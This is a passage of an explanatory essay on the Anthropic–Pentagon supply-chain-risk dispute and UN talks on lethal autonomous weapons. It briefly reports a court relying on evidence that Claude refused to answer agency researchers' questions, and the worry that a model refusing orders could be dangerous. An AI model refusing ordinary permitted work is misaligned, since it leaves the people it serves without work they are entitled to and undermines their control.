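In the California case, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The company cannot alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon is running, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Judge Lin concluded that the label was unlawful retaliation for criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could buy from any company it chose.

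The appeals court asked a narrower question, whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous points because national security was at stake (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). It found that Anthropic could influence the model through training, even without access to it afterwards. It relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, and that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which matters because a model that refused an order in battle could lead to deaths.

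The California order gives a milder account of what seem to be the same two episodes. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label that the company had no objection.

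The appeals court's worry about refusals is fair, but it applies to language models in general. Given the government's concession, Anthropic's contract terms and public criticism set it apart, and the two courts disagree about which led to the label. If the terms did, the Pentagon was choosing suppliers by whether they would do the work, though it used a very severe measure to do so, and if the criticism did, the government was punishing speech.

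On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it not to (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by then. Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first label, but the second stays in force. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), defence contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

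### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order makes "any lawful use" the standard term for companies that sell AI services to the Pentagon. On its face, the clause gives them no say over whether their models help choose targets or control weapons, as long as the use is legal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memorandum to his staff, published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgement is not good evidence of how well that layer works. But the timing shows how little one supplier's refusal can achieve alone, because Anthropic can keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon but can't keep out a rival's model.

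### A supplier or an elected government

The case for the Pentagon is partly democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove the head of a software company. A company's limits can also change whenever its owners or finances change. If ten suppliers each wrote their own rules, a military staff using all ten programs would have to remember which uses each supplier allowed, perhaps during an attack. And if a firm may forbid the use of its software in autonomous weapons, it could on the same principle forbid its use to help an ally.

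Anthropic's case rests on its knowledge of the model and on freedom of contract. The people who train a model may know better than its users where it fails, and the nuclear test in which Claude's advice depended on the language of the prompt partly supports their caution. Nobody has to buy Claude, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, refusing only to sell Claude for two purposes. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk as well.

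The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar other contractors from using Anthropic's products, since a supplier that declines a job does not take a decision away from the government. Anthropic's argument also has a gap. The limit was supposed to replace reliance on the Pentagon's good faith, but it still depends on that good faith because the company cannot enforce the limit or even see whether it is followed.

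Congress could resolve most of this dispute by writing the limits into law. A statute would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it. But it would be slow to change if the limits turned out to be wrong, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months.

### British policy

Britain faces the same choices, and its policy uses similar wording. In June 2022 its Ministry of Defence said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the system's limits in advance.

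The British promise looks stricter than Directive 3000.09, which contains no such undertaking. But the British government has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a drone that hunts for trucks inside an area an officer has marked on a map. The American directive clearly classifies that drone as autonomous and requires senior officials to review it. Britain has a firmer legal duty to review new weapons, because it has joined Additional Protocol I and the United States has not. For software that only recommends targets, neither the directive nor the 2022 policy specifies how long an officer must check a recommendation before approving the strike.

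## The United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty, now with 128 member states, that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 the members, including Britain, accepted a working description of these weapons. Britain still has no official definition of its own. That November the members agreed to spend two more years developing rules, and put off deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

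### A treaty made of protocols

The convention is a framework that sets out how members join, meet and make changes. Separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and a few other types of weapon. A country must accept at least two protocols to join and has to obey only those it accepts.

Members add protocols by consensus, so a single country can block one that it could simply have declined to accept. It may have good reason to, because a protocol that most countries accept makes a weapon look illegitimate everywhere. Over many years, such a protocol can also help create customary law, which binds countries that never joined.

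In 1995 the members restricted a weapon before armies had used it widely. Several countries had worked on lasers that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban for years. The resulting protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if one blinds somebody by accident, as long as the users take feasible precautions.

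The ban on blinding lasers constrained armies little, because they kept the lasers they relied on. It will be harder to draw a line between banned and permitted autonomous weapons, since much of the software that lets a drone hunt for trucks would also let it hunt for soldiers.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

Governments held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that IHL still applies fully to these weapons. Another is that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Neither principle specifies what a person must do before an attack, which helps explain why all the members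 could accept them.

In 2023 the members asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are passages that drafters could later put into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The mandate deliberately left that choice open, so countries that oppose a treaty could take part without conceding anything.

The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting that September (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Much of the bargaining took place in the last week. On Thursday 3 September he circulated a new draft and reminded delegates that they had a day and a half left. On Friday he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its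 deadline, and the group adopted its report that night. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

### Which weapons count

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. Hours before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch read out how members should understand it, and the United Nations published a transcript made by speech-recognition software. The test is whether a system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. The group had rejected proposals to base the test on what a weapon was designed for or mainly did.

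This capability test is the opposite of the approach in the laser protocol, which depends on a weapon's design. Under a capability test, a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by calling a drone a reconnaissance aircraft if it can also pick out a truck and dive on it. The test also seems to cover the Patriot air-defence system even when its crew have chosen to approve each launch, because the battery could still fire without them. Being covered only means that the report's other paragraphs apply to a weapon, not that the weapon is banned.

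A weapon can count as autonomous even if a person has set the characteristics of its targets, so a drone that an officer sends to attack any truck in a district is included. But the report treats a "specific group of targets" differently, and in den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This implies that a missile fired at a column of tanks that an officer has identified falls outside the description, much as it does under the Pentagon's directive.

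The difference between a class and a group could become a loophole. "All vehicles in this district" is a class, while "the convoy that our drone filmed at noon" is a group. But if the weapon arrives two hours later, it must determine on its own which vehicles belonged to that convoy. The chair's explanation doesn't specify how recent or precise the person's knowledge must be.

The word "lethal" also caused arguments, because death is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of its design. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair kept the word during the 2025 talks but added a sentence to clarify that a system used only to damage objects or injure people could still qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon.

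### What the members agreed to forbid and limit

The report combines prohibitions with limits, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. In den Bosch also listed measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

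An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025, gives more detail on these headings. It would have prohibited weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use of a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other weapons and uses, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, but gave no figures. Someone would also have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would have to disable itself.

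The draft's prohibitions largely repeat existing law, which already bans the use of indiscriminate weapons. The limits would add more, because an officer who sent out a truck-hunting drone would have to set an area and a time limit beforehand, whereas current law requires only that the attack as a whole be lawful.

The final text differs from the draft. The table compares the draft with the outcome as Human Rights Watch and in den Bosch describe it.

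| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applies to human control | International law, "in particular" IHL | Law of armed conflict only |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from it | Paragraph removed |
| Ethics | Chain of command must show "due regard" | Reference removed |
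| Capabilities and effects of a weapon | States ensure that crews understand them | States ensure that people can understand them |

Human Rights Watch blames several governments, including Russia and the United States, for the weaker text. It also regrets the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some delegations had objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL, according to the 3 September transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

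In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing for a more technical reason. He said that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the report has no provision against a government building and storing a weapon that it could never lawfully use, or selling one to a less careful buyer. Armenia had wanted the text to address such transfers.

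The small change from "understand" to "can understand" weakened the standard, since a government could meet it by printing a good manual. The reason in den Bosch gave for the change was sensible, because no government can guarantee what a soldier understands. But people could understand the Patriot system used in 2003, and some engineers did, while its crews had learned to trust it instead.

### "Control and human judgment"

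The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and already omitted "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners had used for years. On 4 September, with the talks almost over, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". But In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate used the phrase "control and human judgment" when describing the text.

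In the phrase "human judgement and control", the word "human" need only describe the judgement. A government could argue that control may come from software, such as a program that keeps a drone inside a fixed area, while a person exercises judgement only at launch. Other governments will read the phrase as requiring human control throughout, and both sides could cite the same report.

Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person approved beforehand. It regards every "must" in the report as a reminder of duties a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would have to do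 less than Britain to comply with the report.

This is a reasonable legal position, since a text that calls itself non-binding cannot create new duties. It also shows how little the consensus settled. The members agreed that an officer must exercise judgement, but an officer who approves a recommendation in seconds could claim to have done so, as could one who studies it for an hour.

### Five days in November

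The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By then 76 countries wanted negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128). Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 such members in August. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners asked for a mandate to finish a protocol in one year.

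At the conference, held from 16 to 20 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. The proposal failed because the members could not reach consensus.

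Accounts of who stopped it differ. The Reuters report names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, names the United States and Russia. The Guardian, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reported that Russia actively obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, while the United States did not support binding rules. These accounts are compatible, since a country can oppose a proposal without doing much to delay it. Consensus also leaves no list of votes to check, and a government that shares an objection can stay quiet while another voices it.

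Arguments about procedure took up some of the time and kept members from their ordinary business of reviewing how well countries apply the convention and its existing protocols. Anews reports this without naming who caused the arguments. Russia has used procedural tactics in these talks before. In March 2022, shortly after its invasion of Ukraine, it refused to accept the agenda of a GGE meeting, so the group could only meet informally.

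The members reached the compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The GGE will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the members agreed on "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the verb "elaborate".

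The choice of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled what kind of document the group was writing. Under this mandate, the group could spend two years on a detailed text and then disagree over whether it is legally binding. A country that dislikes the result can still block a protocol in 2028. But the mandate goes a step further than the previous one, since the group is now supposed to produce the instrument itself and not just elements for one.

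Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. She conceded that it fell short of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and complained that the conference had excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. He has a point. Ukrainian and Russian drones that choose their own targets went from rare or nonexistent to reported use in about 18 months, and the GGE will need longer than that to recommend a legal form.

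### What the main countries want

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing law is sufficient, that there is no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It also wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Under such a rule, outsiders would have no standard by which to criticise the drone strike near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, as long as Russia was satisfied with its own controls.

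The United States also thinks that existing law is enough, but it has been more willing to spell out what that law requires. In 2023 it joined Britain and five other allies in proposing draft articles that set out which autonomous weapons IHL already forbids and how to limit the rest. Its own directive permits autonomous weapons after a senior review. A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people would remove an option the Pentagon has chosen to keep.

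China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the GGE that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. But it defined these weapons extremely narrowly. A weapon had to operate without any human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, and strike indiscriminately, among other conditions. Few armies would want such a weapon, since it could attack their own troops. The ban would not cover a drone that searches for targets but can be switched off. In September 2026 China welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which committed it to neither side.

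India wants to keep the subject inside the CCW and has regarded a binding treaty as premature. It expects to face Chinese and Pakistani autonomous weapons, so it has much the same reason for caution as the United States. Israel, too, has long held that existing law is adequate. It already relies heavily on automated defences against rockets, though most treaty proposals would allow them.

According to LB.ua, The Guardian reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one. This is surprising because Ukraine's own drone makers are developing weapons that select targets. Ukraine may expect a protocol to protect its civilians from Russian drones, and may also expect it not to restrict terminal guidance. Its acceptance would matter more if Russia were also willing to join.

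Most of Latin America and several NATO members support a treaty. According to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, France, Germany and 12 other NATO countries were among 42 states that declared an earlier version of the elements ready for negotiation. Britain did not sign, though it often describes the CCW as the right place for these talks.

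The supporters also disagree about what the rules should be. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to let the others attack only things that are military by nature, such as a rocket launcher but not a farmhouse that troops are using. The December draft came close to the second idea by recommending that autonomous weapons be restricted to "military objects". Read literally, the recommendation would also have ruled out targeting people, since a soldier is not an object. The ICRC still asked for an explicit ban in August, which suggests it didn't want to depend on that reading.

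### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by voting, so no single country can block a resolution there. It has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

| Year | Body | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
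| 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Included Russia and the United States |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third, so its position has hardened. China and Israel abstained in 2023. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025 reaffirms that armies must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. The 2026 resolution asks states to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement after the Review Conference.

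The 163 votes in New York are not directly comparable with the roughly 100 countries that backed a treaty in Geneva, because at least 35 of the 163 cannot be members of the CCW, which has only 128. The difference therefore doesn't mean that 60 countries changed their minds. Some may have voted for a general appeal without wanting a binding text on a short deadline. A resolution also commits its supporters to very little, because it is only a recommendation. The votes are good evidence that most governments are uneasy about these weapons, but weak evidence of what those governments would give up.

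### Military AI that the talks leave out

The GGE's description covers systems that can select and engage a target, so most decision-support systems fall outside it. Israel's Lavender had no weapon attached, and an officer approved each strike. The same is true of the Maven Smart System. But if an army connected such a program directly to launchers and removed the approval step, the combination would probably fit the description. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, which need not be housed together.

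The omission has a practical explanation, since the CCW is about weapons and it would be hard to persuade 128 countries to regulate software that is also used for tasks like scheduling trucks. But it means that even a perfect protocol would not have changed how Israeli officers approved names in Gaza, or whether they had 20 seconds or an hour to do it. The draft did ask states to reduce automation bias, but only among users of autonomous weapons, whereas most experiments on this bias involve people reviewing automated advice.

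Governments have addressed military AI more broadly in voluntary agreements. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing countries say they will have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, test systems for clearly defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties. Its main value is probably that allies who share software can ask each other whether they have done the testing.

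The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) brought in more countries, but support has since fallen. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, when about 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, supported a call to action. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint, this time without China. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, did not sign, even though the commitments at all three summits were voluntary.

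Nuclear weapons are the one area where rival powers have found some agreement. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, then the American and Chinese presidents, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The 2022 commitment goes further because it also covers the steps that inform and carry out the decision. If a program wrongly reported an incoming missile attack and a president ordered retaliation, the 2024 statement would be satisfied because a person made the decision. The 2022 commitment would also require people to be involved in informing that decision, for instance by checking the radar data themselves.

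The wording on human control of nuclear weapons appeared in the first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, but not in the version that countries endorsed that November. Outsiders cannot verify any of these statements. They are still useful because every nuclear-armed state shares the danger of losing control of nuclear weapons, whereas a drone that hunts trucks does not pose the same shared danger.

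### A treaty outside the CCW

Countries frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited like-minded governments to agree on a ban within about a year. They negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

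The same approach would produce a stronger text on autonomous weapons. More than 95 countries spoke for a treaty at the Review Conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. If all of them were CCW members, they would exceed 86, which is two-thirds of the membership. The coalition has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. Negotiators there could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants, instead of dropping it to win the signature of a country that would never ratify the treaty.

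Supporters of the CCW reply that such a treaty would mostly bind countries that don't make these weapons. Russia, China, the United States and Israel have all agreed to the GGE's report, for all its deletions. A modest protocol that those four obeyed would save more lives than a strict one they ignored. That is the best argument for patience, but it assumes they will eventually accept a protocol, and Russia said in September that it saw no need for one.

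The landmine treaty influenced even countries that stayed out. The United States stopped using these mines almost everywhere for many years, and the trade in them shrank to very little. Campaigners achieved this partly because mines are easy to recognise and their victims were visible in hospitals in dozens of countries. Investigators can also dig up a mine and identify the factory that made it. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one steered by a pilot, and few deaths have been clearly attributed to autonomous weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have less public anger behind it and less evidence to shame violators.

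Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty should worry supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they were leaving because they feared invasion by Russia, which had never joined, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending its own obligations. These countries had all accepted the moral case against mines. Autonomous drones are likely to be much more useful than mines to a small army facing a large one, so the temptation to leave a treaty restricting them would be greater.

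Governments could pursue both routes by starting to draft a text outside the CCW now and offering it to the GGE, which would give reluctant members a reason to compromise before 2028. If they wait for the group's recommendation, they lose two years and the leverage of having an alternative. But Russia or the United States might use the rival talks as a reason to leave the Geneva talks. Russia has already called discussion in any other forum counterproductive.
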